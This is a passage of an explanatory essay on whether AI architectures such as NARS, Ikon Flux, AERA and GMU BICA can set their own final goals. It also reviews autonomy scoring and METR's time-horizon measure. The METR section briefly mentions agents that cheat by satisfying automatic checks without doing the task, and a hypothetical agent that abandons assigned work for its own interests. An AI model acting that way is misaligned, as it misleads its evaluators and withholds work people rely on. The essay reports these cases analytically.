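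The report illustrates this with an agent that has just driven someone called Boss around a virtual city. Boss gets out, tells the agent to go home and fill the tank, and mentions taking a train. The agent creates a state called Boss-Goal, works out that Boss needs to get to the station, imagines giving Boss a lift, and offers one. Boss would rather walk, so the agent drops the idea. Nobody asked the agent to offer a lift, but the example assumes that it has an innate "meta-goal" of making Boss happy, so the offer is an ordinary derived goal.

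Mental states like I-Imagined are probably the nearest thing in GMU BICA to the Constructor's internal virtual reality. *Designing A Self-Aware Neuromorphic Hybrid* (Samsonovich and De Jong, 2005) describes how an agent could use one to learn to protect a computer network from a hacker. The agent can make five of the 24 internal machines hard to break into and turn one of the others into a trap. It arranges its defenses, then attacks them while pretending to be a hacker. Its first imaginary hacker prefers easy targets, so the agent arranges the hard machines to steer an intruder into the trap. Its second suspects a trap, so the agent has to rethink its defenses. Samsonovich and De Jong accept that game theory or ordinary machine learning could do the job as well or better. They see an advantage in their approach because nobody would have to translate the problem into code for the agent first.

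### A self made of beliefs

All these states belong to a single "I", but no component of the architecture is the self. Samsonovich and De Jong define the self as an imaginary abstraction described by nine built-in axioms. According to these axioms, the self is the only author of the actions the system initiates, stays the same over time, has no parts, and can act independently. The axioms are beliefs rather than facts. The system has parts, but it must think and behave as if its self had none.

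Experience can change the concept of self in NARS, but not these axioms, which are hard-coded in the driving engine, the component that runs the rest of the system. The agent will therefore believe it can act independently whether or not it can, so its own testimony would be worthless as evidence of its autonomy.

The axioms are supposed to help the agent learn. Suppose it has to push a block to a particular spot and doesn't know how. It makes random moves, always from the same starting position, and a few attempts happen to succeed. It looks back at those attempts and assigns "motivations" to its moves, as though it had gone behind the block in order to push it. It combines these into a new schema and comes to believe that it was using that schema at the time. Finally, it tries the schema in new situations and keeps, revises or rejects it.

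This is a clever way to turn luck into skill, and the final test keeps the agent from retaining a schema that doesn't work. But nothing corrects the false memory, which gives the agent reasons it never had for its past actions. An agent meant to choose its values deliberately needs to know why it acted as it did.

### Where the values come from

GMU BICA represents values on a map, an abstract space in which nearby positions have similar meanings. Its three main dimensions run from good to bad, from calming to exciting, and from free to constrained. An artificial neural network implements the map, and other maps of the same kind index the agent's concepts and memories.

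The first values come from a reward and punishment system, which contains primary feelings such as hunger, pain and pleasure. Each feeling is permanently attached to certain schemas, as hunger is to eating. Reinforcement learning then spreads value from these feelings to other things the agent encounters.

The report also describes how an agent could, on its own, imagine states that might become goals, place them on the map, look for actions that would lead to them, and explore the regions that seem interesting. The report compares this to dreaming. A "growing system of values that develops in parallel" guides the exploration, which in turn produces the values. This is possible, since people's tastes develop in much the same way, but it gives a great deal of influence to the earliest values, which come from the designers.

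The report cites experiments with dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms as evidence that such a map can form automatically. A program arranged words in a space according to these relations, and the words differed most along a direction that ran from bad to good. The good end included "honor", "happy" and "perfect", along with "increase", "control" and "polite". The first six dimensions were consistent across three languages.

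This finding about language is interesting, but it is weak evidence about an agent's values because the program had no experiences or desires. It recovered the evaluations that people had already put into their vocabulary. An agent that began with this map would inherit its values from dictionaries, including a general approval of "increase" that would mislead it when a debt was increasing.

Samsonovich and De Jong also write that people will teach such systems as they teach humans, guiding them in developing a personal system of values. They expected that in the near future a robot's personal ideals would take over the function of a program, an instruction or an innate goal.

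### Adopting a new learning goal

Samsonovich models the deliberate part of this process on self-regulated learning, a theory from educational psychology about how good students manage their own studies. The theory describes three phases. In forethought, students analyze the task, set goals and consider how much they value the outcomes. During performance, they monitor and control what they are doing. In self-reflection, they judge the result against a standard and adjust how they see themselves.

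The agent from the virtual city might get lost in the old town, making Boss late for dinner. That night, it could go over the episode and adopt the goal of learning the old town's streets. The steps below are inferred from GMU BICA and the theory of self-regulated learning.

| What the agent does | What supplies the standard |
|---|---|
| Recognizes the late arrival as a failure | The innate goal of making Boss happy |
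| Imagines knowing the streets, or always driving around the old town | Its existing schemas, and whatever its map marks as interesting |
| Places both possibilities on its value map | Earlier rewards, and any guidance from a teacher |
| Commits itself to learning the streets | Its current plans and the nine axioms |
| Tests itself a week later | The target it set when it began |

The agent set only the last standard itself, and it used the others to do so. So at this stage it has built a derived goal, though with unusual care.

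Learning streets could still become a final goal. If knowing streets has led to reward often enough, that knowledge may acquire a high value on the map, and the agent may keep exploring alleys after Boss has moved to another city. This is close to Wang's goal alienation. The Constructor would add the ability to notice, from I-Meta, that the agent is still learning streets though nobody needs it to, and to ask whether it should.

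To answer, the agent has to consult its value map again, so it can judge some of its values only by others. Exploring alleys might use fuel that it needs for something it values more, or conflict with its idea of itself as a careful driver. One of the axioms requires the self to be consistent over time, which gives the agent a reason to remove such conflicts. An agent could give up many inherited values by applying this standard. But the standard would favor whichever values the agent has most of, and two agents that started with different rewards could both become perfectly consistent without agreeing. A critic could then ask what justifies the starting point, which is the general regress argument about choosing final goals.

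It is also unclear how far the agent's ideals could replace its innate goals. The 2005 paper predicts that they will take over, but in the 2008 specification the primary feelings stay permanently attached to their schemas. The two accounts could be compatible, since a person who fasts on principle still feels hunger but acts on the ideal.

### What was specified, built and tested

A team at George Mason University specified GMU BICA as an architecture with eight components: four kinds of memory, an input-output buffer, the cognitive maps, the reward and punishment system, and the driving engine. The team also wrote a design document for the whole system.

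It then built prototypes of the core parts. The report lists basic schema handling, three mental states (now, next and past), three of the four memories, the maps, the buffers and the driving engine. An early version recognized the faces of a cube in a wire drawing and reproduced the Necker effect, in which the front and back of such a cube seem to change places. The list does not include the reward and punishment system, although that system gives rise to the primary values.

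The tests in the report are mostly proposals. In one, a player has to escape from a maze past a guard, but in some rounds the guard is the player's own reflection. Most of the undergraduates who tried it learned to tell the two apart within 10 to 20 rounds, but the report gives no result for the architecture. The team defined cognitive growth as including the ability to develop "general personal values, goals and principles". However, its sample tests of growth involve learning to drive and then learning the traffic rules, or using knowledge of a maze to predict where a fugitive will come out, so an agent could pass both without developing any values.

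Later work also did not test whether a machine can build its own values. In one experiment, a quickly built prototype generated metacognitive states for a virtual robot that had to navigate. In *On the role of metacognition in bootstrapped learning*, Samsonovich and Kitsantas simulated an abstract model to look for general laws of growth.

### A tutor called Cognitive Constructor

Samsonovich's group did run experiments under the Constructor name, with students as the subjects. Cognitive Constructor was a proposal for a tutoring program that would teach people to regulate their own learning. Samsonovich, De Jong and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Critical Components of a Transformative*, argue that most academic failure comes from immature self-regulation skills. One-to-one teaching improves these skills, but few schools can afford it. The full tutor would give students graphical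 tools for planning and reflection. It would also keep a private model of each student's state of mind and use it to decide what help to give.

The 2010 pilot study tested only the first part, with a simplified program that had no such model. Thirty-five students each attempted two problems. One was a linear algebra question about whether a set of matrices spans a space. The other asked for the width of a river, given that two ferries cross it at different speeds and meet twice. For each problem, students received a list of more than 20 facts and steps that might be useful. Each student used the program for one problem, putting the relevant items on the screen and connecting them with arrows to make a plan before solving the problem on paper. For the other problem, they read the list and went straight to paper.

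The program made no statistically significant difference to the scores. A difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 27 percent of the time. Using the program earlier on the other problem made no significant difference either. Nine of the 35 students fell into the ferry puzzle's trap of adding the two distances it mentions. Even so, 91 percent of the students described the program as very helpful.

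Samsonovich and colleagues noted that the averages pointed toward a benefit and suggested that a larger study might confirm it. The next results, reported in *Detecting Student Metacognition and Learning in Problem Solving with Biologically Inspired Cognitive* (Samsonovich, Kitsantas and colleagues, 2011), again showed no significant effect on scores, though many students again said the tool had helped them learn.

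The clearest result of the pilot was that students started each new arrow where the last one had ended far more often than chance would predict. Samsonovich and colleagues concluded that students plan by imagining a sequence of actions forward in time, and that this casts doubt on simple accounts of problem solving based on Soar and ACT-R. Forward planning would also count against AERA and NARS as models of people, since both derive goals by working backward. But people may draw a plan in a different order from the one in which they thought of it. For example, someone who has worked out a route backward from the destination will usually still describe it from the start.

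The tutoring work continued with *Supporting student self-regulation in virtual tutoring through emotionally intelligent cognitive architecture* (Samsonovich and Kitsantas, 2024), which presents a virtual character that encourages students to regulate their learning. The paper reports some support for this approach from a preliminary study. Even if these tutors turn out to work, that would not show that a machine can construct its own values and goals, because the values and goals here belong to the students.

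### Building goals and means together

Prudkov (2025) proposes a different way for a system to arrive at goals, without a map of values. He argues that existing AI rests on two conventional architectures. The first comes from observing animals, whose goals and means, or the criteria for constructing them, are fixed together at birth. A spider, for example, is born with both the goal of catching flies and the means of catching them, a web. The second comes from analyzing human action, and lets an agent construct its goals and its means arbitrarily and independently of each other. Prudkov thinks neither architecture can explain human thinking or is enough for general intelligence. In his alternative, the agent constructs the goal and the means jointly, and chooses the combination that takes the fewest resources to construct.

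Cooking from leftovers shows how a goal and a method can be chosen together. Someone who finds cold rice and two eggs in the fridge and makes fried rice settles what to make and how to make it in one step, whereas someone who decides on risotto and then buys the ingredients chooses the goal first. The agent that got lost in the old town could work like the cook with leftovers. Learning every street might take it 20 hours, and learning to ask passers-by for directions might take one hour, so it would adopt the second goal along with the method.

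This is an attractive account of how people often behave, and it explains why their goals tend to suit their abilities. But effort can't be the only criterion. The goal that takes the least effort is one the agent has already achieved, so an agent that only minimized effort would choose to leave everything as it was. The cook prefers fried rice to an empty plate because of hunger. A machine's preference would have to come from a need or a task that someone has supplied, or from another criterion.

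The criterion of minimal cost works much like a fixed preference for saving effort, though it isn't an original goal in the usual sense. It doesn't describe a state of the world that the agent tries to bring about, and agents with different skills would use it to reach quite different goals. But if designers gave an agent a preference for saving effort, and it chose its other goals accordingly, it would make all the same choices as an agent that used the criterion. The agent also can't use the criterion to decide whether to keep it, except by finding that replacing it would take a lot of effort.

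## How architectures have been scored for autonomy

Ikon Flux, NARS and the Constructor would each give a system control over different things, so it is hard to tell which would be the most autonomous. In a 2012 review, Thórisson and Helgasson tried to compare such designs by scoring nine architectures. Ikon Flux came first and NARS tied for second, but they did not include the Constructor.

### Four dimensions and twenty points

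They marked each architecture from zero to five on the four themes they had drawn from their exploration robot, then added up the marks.

Real-time operation concerns whether a system takes account of time passing in the world. The criteria were how long it works before accepting new information, how quickly it reacts, how far ahead it plans, and whether it ever has to go offline. A chess program that ignores the clock while it looks for the best move would score poorly on this dimension, however fast its processor.

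Resource management concerns what a system does when it has more to process than it can handle. The system needs some way to decide what to ignore and which goals to pursue for now.

Learning covers what a system can learn from (its own actions, watching others, or instructions), how much experience it needs, and what happens when its memory is full. Meta-learning has a separate score because it could affect everything else a system does and few working architectures had it.

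An empty cell in their table means that an architecture severely neglects a dimension. For a five, it must have shown strong results and have strong potential to improve further. They placed the other marks between these two by what they called their "best effort". They also gave a brief verdict on each architecture for each dimension, shortened here:

| Architecture | Real-time operation | Resource management | Learning | Meta-learning | Total out of 20 |
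|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| CLARION | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| LIDA | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| NARS | Yes | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| OSCAR | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 9 |
| Ymir | Yes | Yes, but crude | Only in add-ons | No | 8 |
| Soar | No | No | Yes | No | 7 |
| AKIRA | No | Yes | Partial | No | 7 |
| ACT-R | No | No | Yes | No | 6 |

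CLARION combines explicit rules with neural networks, and it can learn a skill before it learns to state it as a rule. LIDA follows a theory of consciousness in which pieces of information compete to be broadcast to the whole mind. It grew out of a program that negotiated job assignments with US Navy sailors. OSCAR reasons from uncertain information and withdraws conclusions when it finds better arguments. Thórisson's Ymir controls characters that talk with people face to face. AKIRA consists of modules that compete for activation, and researchers have used it to simulate a praying mantis.

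### Why Ikon Flux and NARS did well

Thórisson and Helgasson found no weak point in Ikon Flux. It handles time explicitly, its processes compete for resources according to their importance, and it builds models that can predict events and bring them about. They thought it was the only one of the nine architectures that could reorganize its own structure, because it models its own operation in the same way. It lost some marks because nobody had demonstrated its learning or meta-learning. It also needed much more computing power than the others.

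NARS received a more mixed review. Wang designed it for real-time operation from the start, but it represented time mainly by the order of events, which is less precise when there are deadlines. It allocated processing by priority, but whoever entered the original goals also set their initial priorities. Thórisson and Helgasson thought this made sense for a lasting goal such as survival, but could cause trouble if several users entered tasks without coordinating. They considered its learning strong, although motor commands did not fit naturally into a language designed for reasoning. Its learning mechanisms were fixed, and it could not yet reason about its own performance.

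According to Wang, much of this was out of date because the review relied mostly on a 2006 version of NARS. The newer version could set the priority of incoming tasks itself, had an internal clock, and could connect to sensors and motors while running. His corrections suggest that 15 was too low for the 2012 version, at least by the reviewers' own criteria.

The review's main criticism is that designers tend to ignore time and limited resources, as the low totals near the bottom of the table illustrate. Soar, for example, is designed as if it could always process everything it receives, and when it can't determine what to do, it in effect pauses to work that out. Pausing would be dangerous for the robot while a river was rising. Thórisson and Helgasson argued that adding the ability to handle time and resource limits to a finished architecture would be close to impossible.

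### Checking the marks

The totals do not follow closely from the verdicts. ACT-R has a "yes" only for learning, which is worth at most five points, but its total is 6. It must have at least one point for something it supposedly lacks, perhaps for the simple way it filters what it perceives. LIDA leads OSCAR by six points, although OSCAR has two "yes" verdicts and a "partial" while LIDA has one "yes", a "limited" and a "some". Some of that gap is understandable, since LIDA learns in several ways and can learn what to pay attention to. But another pair of judges starting from the same verdicts would probably arrive at different totals.

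Ikon Flux's four marks total 17, so at least one must be a five, which requires strong demonstrated results. But Thórisson and Helgasson say in a footnote that its principles had not yet had a rigorous scientific evaluation, so its score is only "indicative". The most charitable explanation is that the five was for real-time operation, since Loki had run a theater's stage machinery for twenty days.

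Thórisson and Helgasson's marks are expert opinions about what each design could do, based on publications and a few exchanges with the designers. No common test supports the marks, because each architecture's designers had demonstrated it on their own tasks, which hardly overlapped, and Thórisson and Helgasson knew of no suitable benchmark that was mature enough.

The reviewers also had an interest in the outcome. Thórisson had co-authored the 2009 paper that presented Ikon Flux as a way to make autonomy operational, and the review was partly funded by HUMANOBS, the European project that was developing AERA from Ikon Flux's principles. To their credit, the reviewers disclosed the funding, had Wang comment on a draft, and gave Thórisson's own Ymir only 8. But by 2012 Thórisson was arguing that hand-built systems like Ymir were a dead end, so Ymir's low score supported his case as much as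 Ikon Flux's high score did.

Adding the marks also gives every dimension the same weight, although the two reviewers considered meta-learning less critical than real-time operation. If real-time operation had counted double, NARS would probably have scored higher than CLARION and LIDA, whose handling of time the reviewers found limited.

### What the commentators objected to

None of the four dimensions measures whether a system has any control over its goals. In the commentaries that Duch and colleagues collected, Castelfranchi came closest to this objection. He called the review's account of resource management "weak and a bit biased" because it neglected motivation. Resources are only means, he argued, so a system that decides how to use them is choosing between goals. Suppose the exploration robot has enough energy either to examine an unfamiliar plant or to reach high ground before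 the river rises. To decide how to use that energy, it has to decide whether exploring or surviving matters more.

Thórisson and Helgasson replied that their dimensions were sufficient for a first approximation. Yet they told Mavridis that a fully autonomous system should make its own goals, and their review already contained material for a fifth column on goal creation. It describes a part of CLARION that supplies motivation, and it explains how NARS derives goals from those it receives. Such a column might have changed which systems ranked highest. Loki's team had prevented its drives from evolving, whereas a derived goal in NARS can persist after the goal it came from is gone. Judging by systems that had actually run, NARS would have had a good claim to the higher score.

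Wang objected to the boundary between learning and meta-learning. Suppose system A has a built-in rule for drawing conclusions, and system B stores an equivalent rule as one of its beliefs. Both systems weaken the rule in the same way after it proves misleading. This change counts as meta-learning in A but as ordinary learning in B, so A looks more autonomous even though the two behave identically. Goertzel's two systems with the same ten cognitive processes pose the same problem for definitions of self-programming. Wang added that a system is not more intelligent just because it can modify more of itself, since the changes also need a good justification.

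Thórisson and Helgasson agreed with this last point, but said they were scoring autonomy rather than intelligence. They also accepted that every system needs an invariant core to be at all predictable, and left a clearer definition of meta-learning for another paper. Their reply does not answer the example of A and B, which is about autonomy. The objection affects a quarter of the available points.

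Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin, who worked on LIDA, asked why meta-learning was a priority when nobody had yet built a system with human-level general intelligence. They knew of no agent that had been shown to improve its performance by changing its own architecture while running, and they warned that such a change could disable the agent completely. They suggested that, for the foreseeable future, the best form of meta-learning might be for people to keep designing and testing architectures.

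In reply, Thórisson and Helgasson relied on the argument against hand-coding. They agreed that random changes would probably be catastrophic, but thought a system could simulate and evaluate a change before making it. They cited forthcoming results from AERA as a demonstration. But S1, the agent in the interview experiments published two years later, did not use AERA's functions for controlling its own operation, so McCall and Franklin's request for evidence remained largely unmet.

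They also disputed LIDA's marks, giving four counterexamples to the review's claim that the availability of resources does not affect how LIDA works. One was a timekeeper that ends deliberation and forces a decision. Thórisson and Helgasson thanked them for the clarifications but did not revise the score.

Van der Velde thought the review had left out development. When children learn a language, he argued, their brains change as they learn, and each stage makes the next one possible. He pointed out that real-time operation, resource management and meta-learning are quite limited at the age when human cognitive development is fastest. A two-year-old would therefore score poorly. Thórisson and Helgasson answered that they would classify development as structural learning, which their framework covers. They saw no need for a machine to lose its flexibility with age as people do. Their answer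 accounts for development as a category, but it does not show how to distinguish a low-scoring system that will develop from one that will never improve much.

Two other commentators doubted that one scale could suit every system. Duch described programs that search scientific journals and build models of organisms from what they find. These programs have goals and make plans but don't need to operate in real time. Brandon Rohrer, of Sandia National Laboratories, reported that he had asked for an informal show of hands at a 2009 symposium on whether people would prefer a machine that equaled human performance but explained nothing about the brain, or a perfect model of the brain that could do nothing. About half chose each. ACT-R's designers want to model people, including their limitations, so its last place gives little indication of whether they have succeeded.

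### Later surveys and levels of autonomy

The largest later survey, by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, describes 84 architectures without ranking them. They wanted a "judgment-neutral" account, so they recorded how each architecture handles perception, attention, memory, learning and the choice of actions. They also collected more than 900 practical projects that used these architectures. To qualify, an architecture needed a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. The survey includes seven of the nine architectures from the 2012 review, leaving out AKIRA and the highest scorer, Ikon Flux.

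Engineers of vehicles and software agents usually measure autonomy in levels based on how much a human still has to do. An early example is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It rates an unmanned vehicle by the difficulty of its missions and surroundings and by its independence from human operators. Thórisson and Helgasson found it of limited use for cognitive architectures, partly because its developers mentioned learning only as possible future work.

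*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies a similar idea to software agents. It defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. For example, a very capable programming agent that needs a person to approve every action would have a lower level of autonomy than a simple spam filter that runs for years with nobody watching. Even at the top level, the user may have chosen the agent's goal.

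### Time horizons

The best-known current measure, the time horizon, uses test results instead of expert opinion. It measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR first has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human times. One way to write the curve is

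P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original plot. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

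In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work independently. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

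The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including cases where people failed or METR had to estimate the time. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a horizon measured at 16 hours could be as low as about 7 hours or as high as about 37.

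The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Progressing from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

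Models do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

Time horizons still avoid the worst faults of the 2012 scores. Every system attempts the same kinds of tasks and is scored on its results, and outsiders can redo the calculations. But time horizons cover less of what Thórisson and Helgasson meant by autonomy. METR runs each task six times independently, so an agent can't benefit from earlier attempts. The test can show that an agent copes with a difficult problem, but not that it would get better at its job over a year of doing it.

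### Long tasks and assigned goals

Task length matters for autonomy because a long task requires many decisions that nobody has made in advance. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. In a debugging task that would take a human 16 hours, an agent may set itself hundreds of derived goals, such as reproducing a crash or checking a suspected memory problem. It needs a great deal of what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy.

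However, METR chooses the task and decides what counts as success. In the notation for self-programming, (A, g) → p, the tests make p harder to find but always supply g. A longer horizon therefore doesn't show whether an agent has goals of its own, since an agent could complete the tasks it receives with or without them.

The scoring would penalize an agent for acting on its own goals. Suppose two agents are equally skilled, but one abandons a third of its assignments to work on something it finds more interesting. That agent would have the shorter horizon, however good its other work was. METR also looks for runs in which an agent cheated by satisfying the automatic check without doing the task as intended, and rescores them where necessary. These rules make sense for a test of ability, but they give the highest score to the agent that most reliably does what METR asked.

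A test of goal autonomy would have to leave the agent some choice. Testers could give it a month, a budget and no assignment, then see what it pursued and whether it kept to that when offered a different task. The results would be hard to interpret. An agent that spent the month on mathematics might have come to value mathematics, or its training might have rewarded mathematics so often that it continued unprompted. If it refused every other task, it might only be following a rule its designers had written.

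## Whether a system can choose its own final goals

If an agent with a month, a budget and no assignment works on mathematics, its behavior alone won't show whether it chose mathematics. Whether it did depends on how it gets its goals and what it can do to them afterward. The main designs differ more in what the agent can do to its goals than in how it gets them.

### Four questions about each design

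| Design | Where do its original goals come from? | Can it add derived goals? | Can these outlast or override the originals? | Can it edit the originals, or the machinery that ranks goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | People write drives into the bootstrap segment | Yes | Yes, in principle | By design, at least in part, but Loki's team kept its drives fixed |
| AERA | People write drives into the seed | Yes | Probably not for long, since goals have deadlines | No, though it may switch off its least essential drives when resources run low |
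| NARS | Users enter them while it runs | Yes | Yes | Learning can weaken the originals, but the rules for ranking goals stay fixed |
| Constructor | Built-in feelings, plus guidance from teachers | Yes | Yes, by intention | It is meant to revise its values, but the built-in feelings may be permanent |

The entries for the Constructor describe a proposal and rely on the earlier GMU BICA design. The other entries describe systems that people have built. All four designs start with goals or feelings that people supplied.

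In their 2012 editorial, Thórisson and colleagues classified approaches to self-programming partly by how they treat derived goals. They held that genetic programming and reinforcement learning have no derived goals, because every goal is given or innate. Soar and similar rule-based systems, programs that search through possible states, and programs that learn logical rules from examples all derive goals, but these stay logically dependent on the original goals. In NARS and Ikon Flux, derived goals may become logically independent of the originals.

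A derived goal is logically dependent if the system has a reason to pursue it only as long as it serves the original goal. Suppose a robot is looking for a key to open a door, and someone else opens the door. If the goal of finding the key is dependent, the robot stops looking. In NARS, that goal has its own desire-value and share of attention, so the robot may go on looking. Something similar could happen in Ikon Flux, where every object in memory has its own resilience. Other programs could keep a goal alive after the drive behind it has lost its influence, though nobody has reported this happening in Loki.

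The editorial also groups NARS, Ikon Flux and Soar as systems whose learning about actions and goals may never converge, even with more experience. Two copies of NARS with the same original goals could therefore end up with permanently different goals. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how this might look from outside. Many goals influence the system at once, and their combined influence determines what it does. Over a long life, these goals may form a fairly stable arrangement that serves as the system's personality.

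Unlike most AI systems, such a system could have final goals that nobody gave it. But it would have acquired them through goal alienation, not by choosing them.

### The regress argument

Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) describes a fully autonomous agent as one that decides for itself what its goal or principle of action will be, which Kant called giving "oneself the law". Such an agent might decide to devote itself to knowledge or justice. An agent with a permanent, predetermined goal would not qualify, however cleverly it pursued that goal.

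A regress argument suggests that no machine could fully meet this standard:

1. To choose a final goal, and not just end up with one, a system must prefer it to some alternative.
2. To prefer one goal to another, the system needs a standard for comparing them.
3. Either the system chose this standard, or the standard came from somewhere else.
4. If the standard came from somewhere else, its source indirectly settled which goal the system would choose.
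5. If the system chose the standard, it needed a further standard to do so, and the same two possibilities arise again.
6. The system has made only a finite number of choices, so the series must end in a standard that it did not choose.
7. Therefore, no system chooses its final goals entirely by itself.

Suppose the agent took up mathematics because it learns it faster than any other subject. Its preference for fast learning may have come from its engineers. If it adopted that preference itself, perhaps because fast learners get more done, then it already cared about getting things done. Tracing its reasons back far enough leads to something the agent cared about without having decided to.

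In NARS, the explanation of why the system has its goals ends with the formulas for desire-values. In GMU BICA, it ends with the feelings that give the value map its first values. In Prudkov's proposal, it ends with the preference for goals that take little effort to construct.

A system could generate candidate goals at random without any standard, but it would still need one to choose the best of them. In the commentaries that Duch and colleagues collected, Duch describes creativity as a process in which the mind produces many variations and keeps a few. In his account, past experience influences which variations occur, and values, needs and goals influence which ones survive. If a machine drew lots among its random candidates rather than judging them, it would acquire a goal without choosing it.

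The argument is sound, but it shows only that a system did not choose its first standard. That standard may no longer govern the system. Nobody chooses a first language, and people learn a second with the help of the first, yet some emigrants eventually think only in the second and forget much of the first. A system could likewise use its original standard to adopt another, use that one to adopt a third, and by then reject the original.

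The weakest step in the argument is the claim that whoever supplies a system's standard settles what the system will choose. This is plausible for a standard like "make as many paper clips as possible," but much less so for "do what seems worthwhile on reflection," because the people who supplied that standard might have no idea what the system would choose.

### Needs as a source of goals

Another reply is that the explanation has to end somewhere, but the ending need not be arbitrary. A living thing needs food and safety whether or not anyone has told it to want them. Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, propose building artificial agents around needs of this kind. They distinguish goals, which are complete once the agent reaches them, from needs, which keep coming back. They hold that any goal can be described as a combination of basic needs and lesser ones.

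Their agent has a list of needs. For each need i, it has a long-term priority xᵢ and a current level of dissatisfaction yᵢ. Its motivation to satisfy that need is the product of the two:

zᵢ = xᵢ × yᵢ

After the agent acts, it learns from how much its dissatisfaction has fallen, weighted by the same priorities:

r = Σ xᵢ × (yᵢ before − yᵢ after)

Consider a hypothetical delivery robot with a need for energy, given a priority of 0.8, and a need for novelty, given a priority of 0.2. Its battery is fairly full, so its dissatisfaction for energy is 0.3, but it has driven the same route for weeks, so its dissatisfaction for novelty is 0.9. Multiplying each priority by the matching dissatisfaction gives a motivation of 0.24 for energy and 0.18 for novelty, so the robot is more motivated to head for the charger. If both priorities were 0.5, the motivations would be 0.15 and 0.45, and the robot would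 be more motivated to explore.

The priorities also determine what the robot learns to repeat. Suppose it explores a side street, which lowers its dissatisfaction with novelty to 0.4 but raises its dissatisfaction with energy to 0.4. This outing is worth 0.02 with the original priorities, barely enough to encourage another, but 0.20 with equal priorities.

So the robot's character depends on x, which Kolonin and Krykov call its personality profile. They suggest that x could be built in, like a genetic code, or acquired slowly through development and long-term learning, like a culture. Designers supply the standard if they build it in, and the people around the agent supply it more gradually if the agent learns it from them.

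The robot could also set x itself, but the formula would be a poor guide. If the robot chose its priorities to get the most from the side street, it would put all its weight on novelty and none on energy, and the outing would be worth 0.5. In general, it would come to value whatever it already found easiest to get, and its battery would run down.

Kolonin and Krykov tested a minimal version of their model on one-player ping-pong against a wall. The agent had four needs: to gain rewards, to avoid punishments, to encounter novelty, and to predict what would happen. They varied the priorities of the first two. When rewards and punishments had equal priority, the agent learned more slowly, and in some conditions it could not learn the game at all, because punishment made it less likely to try new strategies. When rewards had higher priority, it learned in every condition. The experiment is good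 evidence that priorities matter for learning, but the agent did not choose its needs or their priorities.

A related view holds that an agent must feel its needs in some way before it can direct itself. According to Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, feelings such as hunger and pleasure give people's thoughts meaning by connecting them to the world, and let people control their actions in a way that counts as their own doing. Kyambadde proposes to reproduce what feelings do in machines, without requiring the machines to have human feelings, which may depend on biochemistry.

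This view bears more on whether a goal belongs to an agent than on whether the agent chose it. A battery reading of 10 percent doesn't matter to a robot unless something in the robot treats it as bad, whereas a hungry person doesn't need to be told why food matters. But the hungry person didn't choose to find hunger unpleasant. Needs, whether or not they are felt, can make an agent's goals matter to it, but they do this by setting a standard the agent didn't choose.

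### Drift, and drives that nobody chose

NARS avoids the regress in a different way. Goal alienation needs no standard for choosing final goals because the system never compares its old purposes with possible new ones, so it does not decide to adopt the goals it acquires by drift. NARS could be autonomous in the sense of having final goals that nobody assigned, but drift does not make it autonomous in the sense of setting its own law.

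The difference matters less if people acquire most of their goals in the same way. Few people who love music remember deciding to love it. According to Wang, people receive their innate drives much as NARS receives its input. Thórisson and Helgasson also remarked that people can't deliberately redesign how they learn because the human brain's principles and structures are fixed. The regress argument implies that people don't choose their final goals entirely by themselves either.

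It seems more sensible to conclude that autonomy doesn't require choosing one's starting point than that nobody is autonomous. A woman who was born with a taste for company and brought up to value hard work can decide that she has worked too much and neglected her friends. Most people would call that decision hers, even though she is using one standard she didn't choose to correct another.

A daughter whose parents brought her up to take over the family firm can still leave it if she can examine what she was taught and act on her conclusions. By this standard, the source of a machine's drives would matter less than whether it could reconsider them, even if its designer, unlike evolution, chose those drives to produce certain decisions. Of the four designs, only the Constructor makes such reconsideration a central aim, and it has the least evidence behind it.

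### Why a rational agent might never change its goal

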